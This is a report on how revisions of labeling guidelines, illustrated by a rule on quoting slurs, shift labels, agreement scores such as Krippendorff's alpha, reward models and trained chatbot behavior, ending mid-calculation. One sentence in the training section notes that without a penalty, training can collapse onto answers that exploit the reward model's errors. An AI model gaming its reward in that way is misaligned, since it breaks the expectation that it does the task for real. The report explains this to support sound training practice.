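# How revisions of labeling guidelines change what AI models learn to value

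## What are labeling guidelines, and how do they reach a model's behavior?

A labeling guideline is a set of written instructions for judging an AI model's answers. Companies that build chatbots give these instructions to labelers, the people who compare and rate the answers, and increasingly to other AI models that do the same work. The companies then train the chatbot to give answers like the ones that were rated highly. They revise the instructions often, usually for ordinary reasons such as an unclear sentence or a case nobody had thought of. These edits can lead a chatbot to allow something it used to refuse.

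Take one rule: may a model repeat a slur that the user typed? Suppose a user pastes in an abusive message from a coworker, slur included, and asks for help with a complaint to the personnel department. One answer quotes the message in full. Another paraphrases it and leaves the slur out. If the guideline forbids slurs in any answer, a careful labeler prefers the paraphrase. If it forbids only slurs that the model introduces itself, the same labeler may well prefer the full quotation, since a complaint is stronger with the exact words. Neither choice is a mistake. Contract workers who rate Google's Gemini received a rule of the second kind in 2025, the journalist Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian, in an article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted in full. (Google replied that such ratings do not directly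 affect its models.)

### From the guideline to the trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and unusually detailed public account of how labels shape a model. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

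OpenAI used those pairs to train a reward model, a second model that only scores answers. Training adjusts this model until it usually gives the higher score to the answer labelers preferred, and a wide gap between two scores means a confident prediction of the labelers' choice. The main model then wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them in place of the labelers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

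The reward model receives prompts, answers and labelers' choices but not the guideline itself, so it can learn the rule about slurs only from patterns in those choices. If few of the labeled cases involve users who typed the slur first, the reward model has few examples of the rule and may learn something broader (offensive quotations are fine) or narrower (they are fine in complaints).

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Even that group's preferences depended on the instructions. OpenAI instructed contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

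A language model can also do the labeler's job. The developer gives it the prompt, the answers, and a rubric (a list of criteria), and it returns a choice or a score. These judgments can be used to make comparison pairs like those from human labelers, or they can serve directly as the reward. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many teams new to the field skip human data because of its cost and trouble, and that nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how they balance human and AI judgments.

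People are still part of the process. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI still employs human raters, and that they cheated at the work by using AI. AI graders also have biases that are not part of any rubric. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes Google's own guidance, which lists a preference for longer answers and a sensitivity to the order of the options.

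For guideline revisions, the main difference between human labelers and AI graders is speed. An AI grader applies a new rule from the next answer it scores, while people need new training first.

### What a codebook contains

Social scientists faced the same problem long before chatbots. In content analysis, researchers sort news stories, advertisements or interview answers into categories so that they can count and compare them. They call the labelers coders and the instructions a codebook or protocol. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, write that different observers who work independently from common instructions should produce the same data, within a tolerable margin of error. Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely the observers agree, corrected for chance.

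A good codebook has more in it than a list of categories. In a study of Korean psychiatrists' views on generative AI, *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, each code came with a label, a working definition, criteria for including a passage, criteria for leaving it out, and quotations as examples. The slur rule would look something like this in that form:

- Label: slur introduced by the model.
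- Definition: the answer contains a slur that does not appear in the user's message.
- Include: altered spellings, and slurs in other languages.
- Exclude: exact quotation of the user's own text.
- Example: the workplace complaint, with one answer that falls under the label and one that does not.

Coders immediately find gaps in a codebook. For example, it may have no rule for a response that spells out a word the user typed as a first letter and three asterisks. Its author seldom thinks of that case before a coder encounters it.

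OpenAI's labeling instructions for InstructGPT were effectively a codebook. They defined helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each (a helpful answer does not assume that "football" means the American game). When these criteria conflicted, labelers were to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher in most cases. They were to depart from this only if the other answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

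A separate set of instructions, for a test on toxic text, covered something close to the slur question. Labelers rated each output's toxicity both outright and relative to the input, so an output could count as no more toxic than expected given the text the model had to continue.

### The refinement loop

Content analysts expect the first draft of such a document to contain mistakes, so they try the codebook on a small sample, look at where coders disagreed, and revise the rule behind each disagreement. SIUE SIM Lab's *The Sampling Plan and Pilot Test*, a textbook chapter, teaches analysts to follow these steps and document them. The pilot in the Korean study was meant to catch problems such as neighboring codes that overlapped and short replies that coders could not place consistently.

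*Local professionals' perceptions of health assets in a low-SES Dutch neighbourhood* describes a codebook that began as version 1.0, was refined after one interview and again after five, and ended as version 2.0. Revision on this scale is ordinary. The codebook in *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data* went through "many iterations" before the researchers agreed on it. Even when researchers borrow a finished codebook, most need to tailor it to each study, according to Cleveland State University's *Human Coding Sample Materials*.

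Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, recommend that coders practice on similar material from outside the study until they agree well enough, and only then start on the real material. The codebook should not change after that. If it has to, the researchers should recode the earlier material so that every label in the final data follows the same rules. Lacy and colleagues recommend using new coders for the second pass, because people who have already coded an item no longer judge it independently. They also want at least one coder who did not help write the codebook, because its author knows a good deal that isn't written in it.

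Commercial labeling often skips the freeze and the recoding. In a typical purchase of preference data, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions with many corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration. At OpenAI, the instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as the researchers changed their questions, amended confusing passages and better understood what they wanted to measure. Their reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Unless someone removes or redoes the older labels, a dataset like that mixes judgments made under several versions of the instructions, and the training algorithm treats them all alike.

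Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches. This may remove some labels made under abandoned rules, but only by accident, because buyers discard these labels for poor quality. The labels they keep can still include ones made carefully under an abandoned rule.

Developers have decent reasons for working this way. They want labels on answers from their current model, and those labels become less useful as the model changes. Lambert estimates that even a small contract costs around half a million dollars, and few managers would pay to have the same items labeled twice. But one Gemini rater told the Guardian that guidelines changed too rapidly for raters to enforce them consistently. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes what one would expect when guidelines are revised while labeling continues.

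### Criteria drift: people revise because they look

Developers probably can't write the final guidelines before labeling starts just by thinking harder, based on evidence from Shankar and colleagues (2024) in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people who build software on language models try to define a good output for a small task. A model had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, and the participants had up to 40 minutes to grade the results and settle on criteria, which a tool called EvalGen turned into automatic checks.

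Shankar and colleagues found that participants changed their criteria as they graded, and called this criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a type of bad output they had not imagined, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with the rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun and marked down any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted the rule to be that *most* of the names were proper nouns.

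This happens because people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one participant, who was wondering what to do about names that came from hashtags. Another mentioned twice that they had given an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. Consistency therefore shouldn't be the only goal, since graders who follow a fixed rule can keep making judgments that nobody holds any more.

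A study of nine experienced developers doing one toy task can't establish how often criteria shift in a labeling workforce of hundreds. The researchers doubted that the drift would stop if people had more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. They compared this to teachers who adjust a grading scheme as they read more student work, and then regrade. With chatbots, the outputs also keep changing, because each round of training produces a new model that can fail in new ways. There is therefore little reason to expect the guideline to reach a final version.

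Many revisions are plain improvements. Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it forced labelers to speculate about how someone might use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Labelers can answer these with much less guesswork, but they no longer have a place to record a harm that nobody thought to list.

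The proper-noun case is harder to judge, and the wording of the new rule isn't enough to decide it. "Most" may be the fairer standard, or the two participants may have lowered the standard to match the model's existing performance.

### Guideline revision, codebook drift and labeler drift

People's criteria can change even when the written guidelines don't, so it helps to distinguish changes in the text from changes in practice. A *guideline revision* is a change to the written text, such as an edit to the slur rule, which a comparison of the two versions would show. *Codebook drift* is a change over time in the rule that the labels follow, whether or not the text changes. *Labeler drift* is a change in how one person applies the same text, for example between January and June.

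A revision that only corrects spelling causes no codebook drift, but drift without a revision is common enough that content analysts worry about it. Lacy and colleagues note that coders are trained orally, and that the discussions that shape the rules may not end up in the protocol. A chat room like OpenAI's could work the same way. If a researcher replies there that slurs in song lyrics are fine, everyone who reads the reply has a new rule, but the document is unchanged.

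Working conditions can also change how raters apply a guideline, even if its text stays the same. One Gemini rater saw the time for each task fall from 30 minutes to 15, which left less time to follow an instruction to check facts. When two Gemini raters disagreed, they had to reach consensus, and one rater said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing answers. If that happens regularly, the labels reflect the views of the more forceful raters, regardless of the guideline's text. For disagreements found in a reliability check, Lacy and colleagues recommend assigning one of the disputed values at random, because discussion lets an unknown amount of personal bias into the data.

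AI graders do not get tired or give in to a colleague, but they can still apply the same written rule inconsistently. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer Summit described how the same test case could receive inconsistent verdicts after the grader's underlying model changed. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, that AI graders are more lenient about a rule when they check it as part of a larger set than when they check it alone. If so, adding ten unrelated rules could make graders more lenient about the slur rule even if its wording stays the same.

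Labeler drift is, in principle, the easiest of these to test for, by giving the same person the same items again after some months. Content analysts call the agreement between the two rounds intracoder reliability, and Lacy and colleagues ask for it whenever coding runs over a long period. Labelers who drift in different directions mainly add noise. But if they drift together, perhaps because months of abusive text have dulled everyone's reaction to it, the labels as a whole follow a new rule, and labeler drift amounts to codebook drift.

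### Model values, and from whom a change is hidden

In this report, *model values* means a model's stable tendencies in what it prefers, permits and refuses. The term implies nothing about what the model feels or believes. These tendencies can be observed. For example, one could give a model several hundred requests in which the user typed a slur, phrased in many ways, and count how often the answer repeats it. If one version of the model repeats the slur in 5 percent of cases and the next does so in 60 percent, and the figures hold up when the requests are reworded, then the model's values on this point have changed.

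A guideline revision may change too few labels to affect the model's behavior. The behavior may also change for unrelated reasons, such as new training text.

A rule change is hidden from anyone who cannot detect it from the information they have, even if nobody concealed it. Users are usually in this position because they see one answer at a time. When a model stops refusing a request, they cannot tell whether the rule changed or the answer varied by chance.

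Outside evaluators are better placed to detect a change, because they can run the same requests on the old and new models and count the differences. But they don't have the guideline, so they can only guess why the results changed. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from a university center that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave Google zero points for explaining how it acquires its data. Google had mentioned human preference data as part of its later training without saying how it was collected. Outsiders cannot learn much from openly released models either, because as of 2026, according to Lambert, none came with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

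Labelers see the guidelines, but usually only the current version. Someone who joined after a revision hasn't read the earlier rule, so they can't compare the two. Labelers may also not know what their ratings are for. "We had no idea where it was going," the Gemini rater said of the work.

A few years later, the developer's staff inherit a file of labels in which each row holds a prompt, two answers and a choice. Unless somebody recorded which version of the guideline was in force, rows from before the revision look the same as rows from after it. An engineer who reuses the file trains the next model on labels made under two different rules without knowing it. The colleagues who could have explained the change may have left, and their chat messages about it may be gone too.

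## Can agreement among labelers reveal that a guideline has changed?

An inherited file of labels often comes with an agreement score, which measures how closely two or more labelers agreed when judging the same sample of answers. Comparing these scores over time can miss a guideline revision. If the score was 0.82 in March and 0.81 in September, the labelers may still have applied different rules in the two months, because each score compares labelers only with their colleagues in the same month and neither measures whether the September labelers would have agreed with the March ones.

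### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who developed alpha, uses "reliability" for three different things. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines them roughly as follows:

- *Stability*: one labeler gives the same labels again later (intracoder reliability, the test for labeler drift).
- *Reproducibility* (or replicability): different labelers, working independently from the same instructions, give the same labels.
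- *Accuracy*: the labels match a standard that people already trust.

Routine agreement checks test only reproducibility, for good reasons. Stability is weaker evidence because a stable labeler may repeat the same mistake. Accuracy would be stronger evidence, but testing it requires a trusted standard, such as an answer key from the company's policy team, and if that standard covered all the data, labelers would be unnecessary. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore call reproducibility arguably the strongest and most feasible kind of reliability to test. In *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, Krippendorff (1992) argued that researchers can't compare their data with a reality nobody has observed, so without an outside standard, reproducibility is the only criterion they can measure.

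His argument fits labels about values rather well. No outside fact settles whether a chatbot may quote a slur in a complaint, so the policy team has to base its answer key on some version of the guideline. If the team updates the key along with the guideline, labelers who follow the new rule look as accurate as before. If it forgets to, their measured accuracy drops. That drop would be a real sign of the revision, but a manager could easily mistake it for carelessness and retrain everyone on the old rule.

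A reproducibility check holds the instructions constant by definition, so it can't replace a comparison between versions. To compare two versions, someone has to label the same items under both, as in a bridge study.

### How to calculate alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general formula:

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Do is the observed disagreement. With two labelers and two categories, it is the share of items on which they split. De is the disagreement one would expect by chance. To find it, put all the judgments into one pool, forget which item each belongs to, and ask how often two judgments drawn at random would differ. If the pool holds n judgments, of which n1 are "violating" and n0 are "acceptable", then

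De = 2 × n0 × n1 / (n × (n − 1))

Alpha is 1 when the labelers never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as they would by chance, and below 0 when they disagree more often than that.

Krippendorff illustrates the correction for chance with two observers, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into 0s and 1s. They agree on six, but 14 of their 20 judgments are 0s, so random draws from the pool of judgments would match about 56 percent of the time. Observed disagreement (Do) is 0.40 and expected disagreement (De) is 0.44, so alpha is only 0.095.

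Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least .800, drawing only tentative conclusions from data between .667 and .800, and discarding anything lower. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) describe the .800 cutoff as rather strict and add that Krippendorff allowed different standards in different circumstances.

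Engineers who train models sometimes accept much noisier labels than this. Baden and colleagues mention AI research suggesting that unreliable labels can still carry a usable signal if the disagreements are relatively unstructured. Random errors roughly cancel out in a large dataset, but a guideline revision shifts the labels on one kind of item in one direction, so collecting more labels under the new rule doesn't remove the shift.

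### A revision that leaves alpha almost unchanged

Suppose version 1 of a guideline forbids any slur in an answer, and version 2 forbids only slurs that the model introduces. Two labelers judge the same 100 answers under each version. The numbers below are invented, but the calculations use Krippendorff's method.

| | Within version 1 | Within version 2 | Version 1 against version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
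| Both judgments "violating" | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Both judgments "acceptable" | 62 | 86 | 66 |
| Split | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Do | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| De | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Alpha | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Under version 1, the 30 shared "violating" verdicts and 8 splits make 68 "violating" judgments out of 200, and the other 132 are "acceptable". De is 2 × 68 × 132 / (200 × 199), or 0.45, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.45, or 0.82. Under version 2, the labelers split half as often, but De also falls by about half because violations are rarer, which makes chance agreement more likely. Alpha is 0.81.

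The last column compares the final labels, after someone has settled half of the split items as "violating" and half as "acceptable". There are 34 violations under version 1 and 12 under version 2, and all 12 were among the 34. The other 22 answers changed from "violating" to "acceptable", a flip rate of 22 percent, and alpha between the versions is 0.38. If two labelers working under one guideline had produced this alpha, the company would have to discard the data under Krippendorff's thresholds.

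A coordinator who runs only the routine checks sees the first two columns, and both scores pass. Simple percent agreement would look even better, rising from 92 to 96 percent.

The difference of 0.01 also means little, because it is much smaller than the uncertainty in alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff calculated alpha for five observers who judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles. It was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval of 0.71 to 0.81, which they obtained by recomputing alpha on thousands of random resamples of the judgments. For two labelers and 100 items, the interval around 0.82 would run from roughly 0.70 to 0.94. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures in language research, James (2026) recommends reporting such intervals and analyzing the pattern of disagreements, which a single score leaves out.

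The choice of measure also matters a little. Many researchers use Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa's baseline reflects each observer's own habits, so systematic disagreement can inflate it. In the example, 34 violations were found under one version and 12 under the other. A search for revisions should count that difference, but kappa's baseline already allows for it, so kappa between the versions is 0.42, slightly higher than alpha.

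The coordinator might do better to watch the share of violations, which fell from 34 percent to 12. Here the labelers judged the same answers twice, so the fall must come from the labeling. In ordinary work, they judge new answers each month, and the share could fall because the model improved or because fewer users typed slurs. A revision can also leave the share unchanged. Suppose a different version 2 permits 17 of the 34 answers that were violations and forbids 17 that were permitted, say those that spell slurs with asterisks. The share stays at 34 percent, but alpha between the versions drops to 0.25.

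Overall label shares are even less useful for detecting a guideline change in comparison data. When a labeler picks the better of two answers and software shuffles their order, each position wins about half the time under any guideline, so the shares stay about the same when the guideline changes.

Alpha can also change when the rule hasn't. Suppose the labelers still split on 8 answers in 100, but in a month with few violations they agree on a violating label for only 4. Percent agreement is still 92, but alpha falls from 0.82 to 0.46. A coordinator who treats every fall in alpha as a sign of a revision will spend much of the time investigating changes in the mix of items.

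### Labels that move while agreement stays flat

Something like the invented example has happened with real labelers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in texts, then labeled the same items again later. Agreement among them hardly moved, with an alpha of 0.319 the first time and 0.327 the second, even though many individual labels had changed. When the researchers compared each person's new labels with their old ones, alpha averaged only 0.442.

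Agreement was poor in both rounds, so some of the changes in labels are surely noise, and some may be learning. The paper points out that labelers who become more competent cannot agree perfectly with their earlier labels. Experts were more consistent with their own earlier labels than the other labelers were (0.514 against 0.394), but they too changed many labels.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a similar instability in a single expert reader, who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. One reader and three myths are very little evidence. Still, Shvets rightly points out that research on labeling mostly compares different people at one point in time, so it shows little about how one person's labels change.

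These results also make the 0.38 in the worked example harder to interpret. If labelers on some task agree with their own earlier labels at only 0.44, an alpha of 0.38 between two guideline versions is little evidence of a new rule, because they might have scored about the same under an unchanged guideline. The coordinator therefore needs to have some labelers judge the old items again under the old guideline, as a baseline. If that baseline is near 0.8, a score of 0.38 between versions would be hard to explain without the revision.

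### When agreement does fall after a change

Routine agreement checks can reveal a revision if labelers adopt it at different times. If one labeler in a pair is using version 2 while the other is still using version 1, their agreement should be near 0.38, the agreement between labels from the two versions, and the coordinator would notice at once.

*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) may contain a dip of this kind. Two annotators classified psychological defense mechanisms in supportive conversations, over four training rounds of ten dialogues each. After every round they met to discuss disagreements, and the team updated the codebook. Kappa dipped to 0.426 in the second round, when the team introduced a simplified protocol, then rose to 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth. The annotators may have needed a round to learn the new procedure, or the second set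 of dialogues may have been harder, since each round used different ones.

If the dip in agreement came from the new protocol, more training for the labelers made it go away. Low agreement can signal a change only until everyone has adopted it, and by then the new rule governs every label. Someone who later sees only the final score has no reason to suspect that an earlier rule existed.

With AI graders, agreement may not dip at all, because a developer can give every copy of the grader the new rubric at the same moment.

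### AI graders repeat themselves very well

Some developers check an AI grader by running it several times on the same items. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, show how little such a check can establish. They had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same throughout, and only the layout of the task changed:

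- The model judged offensive language and hate speech separately, or together with one or the other first.
- It received the tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave only the labels, or also stated its confidence in them.

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs. Each model completed each design three times, producing about 756,000 labels for each of the two categories.

When a model repeated the same design, the median kappa was 0.91. When Reiter and colleagues compared different designs, using each model's most common label over its three runs, the median fell to 0.76. Taking the most common label removes some of the random variation between runs, so most of the fall must come from the designs. (The two figures use slightly different forms of kappa, since one compares three runs and the other two designs.)

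The share of tweets that a model labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and the design. Much of that spread came from the choice of model, but layout also mattered. Showing tweets in batches lowered the share of offensive-language labels by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points, so a developer who asks for scores to find uncertain labels also changes some of the labels. Batching raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

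People are sensitive to layout too. An earlier experiment had collected 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets on five versions of a labeling form. Across those versions, the share of tweets that people labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share they labeled hate speech 2.7 points. Across the six model designs that, like the human forms, didn't ask for confidence scores, the models' figures were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times as large. Across all 12 designs they were 5.6 and 5.7 points, but that comparison is less fair. Even the smaller ratios are rough, since people and models did not get the same set of versions.

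The effects sometimes also differed in direction. Judging both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't test a new form on people and assume that an AI grader will react the same way.

Reiter and colleagues did not revise any rule in this experiment, so the 0.76 does not estimate how many labels a new definition would change. A narrow edit to the slur rule might affect fewer labels than a change of layout, and a broad one many more. They also did not train a model on the labels, and their seven models include none of the strongest from late 2026. The warning about repeated runs still applies to revised guidelines. A developer who finds a kappa of 0.91 under one setup learns that the grader is consistent there, but almost nothing about the labels it would give under another.

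The results also make it harder to interpret comparisons between guideline versions. Suppose a company rewrites a definition in its rubric and also starts grading answers in batches in the same update. Some labels will probably change because of the batches alone, and anyone who compares the old labels with the new will attribute the whole change to the definition. To separate the two effects, the company would need to change one thing at a time. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs while keeping the items and the model fixed, and reporting the model version, prompt, layout and collection date as part of the measurement.

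### Agreement from unwritten rules

Human labelers usually agree more after training, but better understanding of the guideline may not be the only reason. *Codeertraining* (Bernts and Hak, 1993), a Dutch article on coder training, examines five excerpts from conversations in which a researcher trained two coders to classify answers to open-ended questions. In Bernts and Hak's reading, the coders were also learning practical rules that the coding instructions did not contain, so the rise in agreement may be partly an artifact of the training. Five excerpts can't show how common this is.

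Training of this kind can cause codebook drift that doesn't show up in alpha. If one trainer tells two labelers to let quotations pass when in doubt, and next year's trainer tells them to be strict, alpha can be high both times.

Krippendorff sets strict conditions for this reason. Coders must work independently, without talking about the task, from identical written instructions "and only these". Any training must be repeatable by others elsewhere. He warns that several ordinary practices produce deceptively high agreement, including hiring close acquaintances as coders, training them thoroughly without documenting it, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus. The Gemini raters who had to reach consensus when they disagreed were following the last of these practices.

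When labelers who have never discussed the work with each other reach the same labels from the text alone, the text must contain most of the rule, so an archive of old guidelines is a fairly good record of what the labelers were doing. The archive is missing part of the rule if the labelers reached agreement through meetings, and even a line-by-line comparison of every version could then miss an important change.

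*Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) shows how hard it is to tell these sources of agreement apart afterwards. Ten annotators labeled three sets of 50 documents. After each set, they discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 to 0.88. According to the paper, the sessions helped the annotators reach a consensus and get used to the guidelines. That is plausible, but the scores don't show whether the improvement came from clearer text, habits the group formed in its discussions, or an easier third set. After the training, each remaining document went to a single annotator, which saved time but made it impossible to keep measuring agreement.

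One way to look for unwritten rules is to add an annotator who knows only the written ones. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) did this, though apparently not for that purpose, when a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round. The newcomer labeled 66.7 percent of the items as stigma, while the other two labeled 30.0 and 24.7 percent. The newcomer's agreement with them was 0.08 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

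The experienced pair may have shared an understanding of stigma that wasn't written in the guideline, or the newcomer may have been careless or had an unusually broad idea of stigma. One newcomer isn't enough to tell which, but two or three would help a good deal. If the newcomers agree with each other but not with the experienced pair, unwritten rules are the likely cause. If the newcomers also disagree with each other, the guideline is probably too vague.

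### Is high agreement still worth having?

High agreement seems worth having even if it can't detect revisions. A guideline that two careful people read in opposite ways gives the reward model contradictory examples to learn from. Comparing versions also requires agreement within each one, since labelers who can't agree under version 1 have no settled rule for version 2 to change. But a good score doesn't prove that the labels follow the intended rule. Baden and colleagues quote Krippendorff's view that "reliability is only a prerequisite to validity", where validity means that the labels capture what they are supposed to.

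A more troubling objection is that the pursuit of agreement can itself change the rule. A coordinator who has to reach 0.80 will look for the items that labelers split on and rewrite the rule to settle them. The quickest way is often to narrow it. Baden and colleagues describe narrower instructions as the universal response to difficult coding decisions, and warn that researchers who put agreement above all else risk "buying reliability at the cost of validity".

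Suppose the slur rule forbids answers that "use a slur to demean someone", and labelers keep disagreeing about what counts as demeaning. The coordinator replaces the phrase with a list of forbidden words. Labelers now agree almost perfectly, since anyone can check an answer against a list. But the new rule allows an answer that demeans a group without using a listed word, and it forbids a history lesson that quotes one. Alpha stayed level in the worked example even though the rule changed. Here it would rise, and most people would take that for an improvement.

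*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) provides a milder example. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. As the team refined its guidelines over four sets of items, agreement rose more sharply at the third, after the guidelines limited the task to controversial content. The annotators may have become better at finding enthymemes, or the narrower category may have made their job easier. Limiting the scope can be sensible, but the labels from before and after the change don't describe quite the same thing.

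The same team left one annotator out of the final phase because their work was inconsistent, particularly toward the end of each set, which suggested lapses of attention. That also sounds reasonable, but the team asks in the paper where error ends and legitimate variation begins, and this is harder to answer for labels about values. A company that drops the labelers who most often disagree with the majority will raise its alpha, but it may also drop everyone who had a good reason to read the rule differently.

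Some disagreement comes from the items themselves, and no amount of labeler training would remove it. Baden and colleagues call it valid disagreement when it is replicable and reflects something true about the text. A text may give too few clues to its meaning, support several meanings at once, or fit more than one category equally well. Suppose a user jokingly applies a reclaimed slur to themselves, and the chatbot repeats it in a friendly reply. If one group of labelers splits evenly on whether the reply is demeaning, and a second independent group does too, the split probably comes from the exchange itself. If the labelers in the second group agree with each other, the first group may just have had poor instructions.

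A developer can't leave every such case open, because the chatbot will either repeat the word or not. So a company may have good reasons to narrow a rule, even to a crude one that everyone applies the same way. But someone should make that choice by deciding what the chatbot may say, rather than by trying to meet an agreement target. When alpha rises after a revision, the coordinator can check the new labels on the items that labelers used to disagree about. If nearly all of those items now get the same label, the revision probably changed the rule rather than just clarifying its wording.

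## How does a changed label become a changed model?

Once labelers follow a new rule, their choices affect the model through two calculations. The first turns the choices into scores, and the second turns the scores into the probability that the model gives each kind of answer. Both can be done by hand for a single rule, and they show how a company that mixes labels from two versions of its guidelines can end up with a model that follows neither version.

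In the earlier workplace complaint example, answer A paraphrases the coworker's message, as the old guideline requires, and answer B quotes it in full, including the slur, as the new one allows.

### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in this form:

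P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a labeler picks A. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95 percent if it is higher by 3. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability.

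The formula also works backwards. If labelers choose A with probability p, the score gap must be

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm and p / (1 − p) is the odds of choosing A. When labelers choose A 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is log 4, or 1.39.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose between answers as if each had a single score for a given prompt. If labelers prefer A to B at odds of 4 to 1, and B to C at 4 to 1, the model requires them to prefer A to C at 16 to 1, but real labelers may not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) mentions cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert objects more broadly that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the labeler's own culture, and that preferences drift during labeling and afterwards.

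Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training brings the rates at which a reward model predicts one answer will be preferred to another as close as possible to the rates in the data, giving more weight to comparisons that occur more often. If any Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the rates in the data exactly, the best-fitting scores do. With only two kinds of answer, such scores always exist as long as neither kind wins every time. The proof makes no assumption about who produced the labels or why, so training treats a rate that comes from two contradictory rules the same as one that comes from a single rule.

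### From scores to behavior

The developer now trains the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those it learned from. Without a penalty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit its errors. The training therefore maximizes

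average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π (pi) stands for the probabilities with which the trained model gives each answer to a prompt, and π_ref for those of the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away. The best possible π is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

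where y is an answer, r(y) is its score, exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a theorem, and *EXACT* (2026) gives a short proof that no other π does as well. It describes an ideal, though. Actual training algorithms only approximate it, because computing time is limited and a change to the model for one prompt also affects its answers to others.

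With two kinds of answer Z cancels, and the two formulas combine into one:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (odds that labelers choose A)^(1/β)

If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so training squares the labelers' odds.

### Old and new labels in one pool

Suppose labelers choose the paraphrase 80 percent of the time under the old guideline and 30 percent under the new one. The company trains on both sets of labels together, and 60 percent of them are old. In the pool, labelers choose A at a rate of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the results are:

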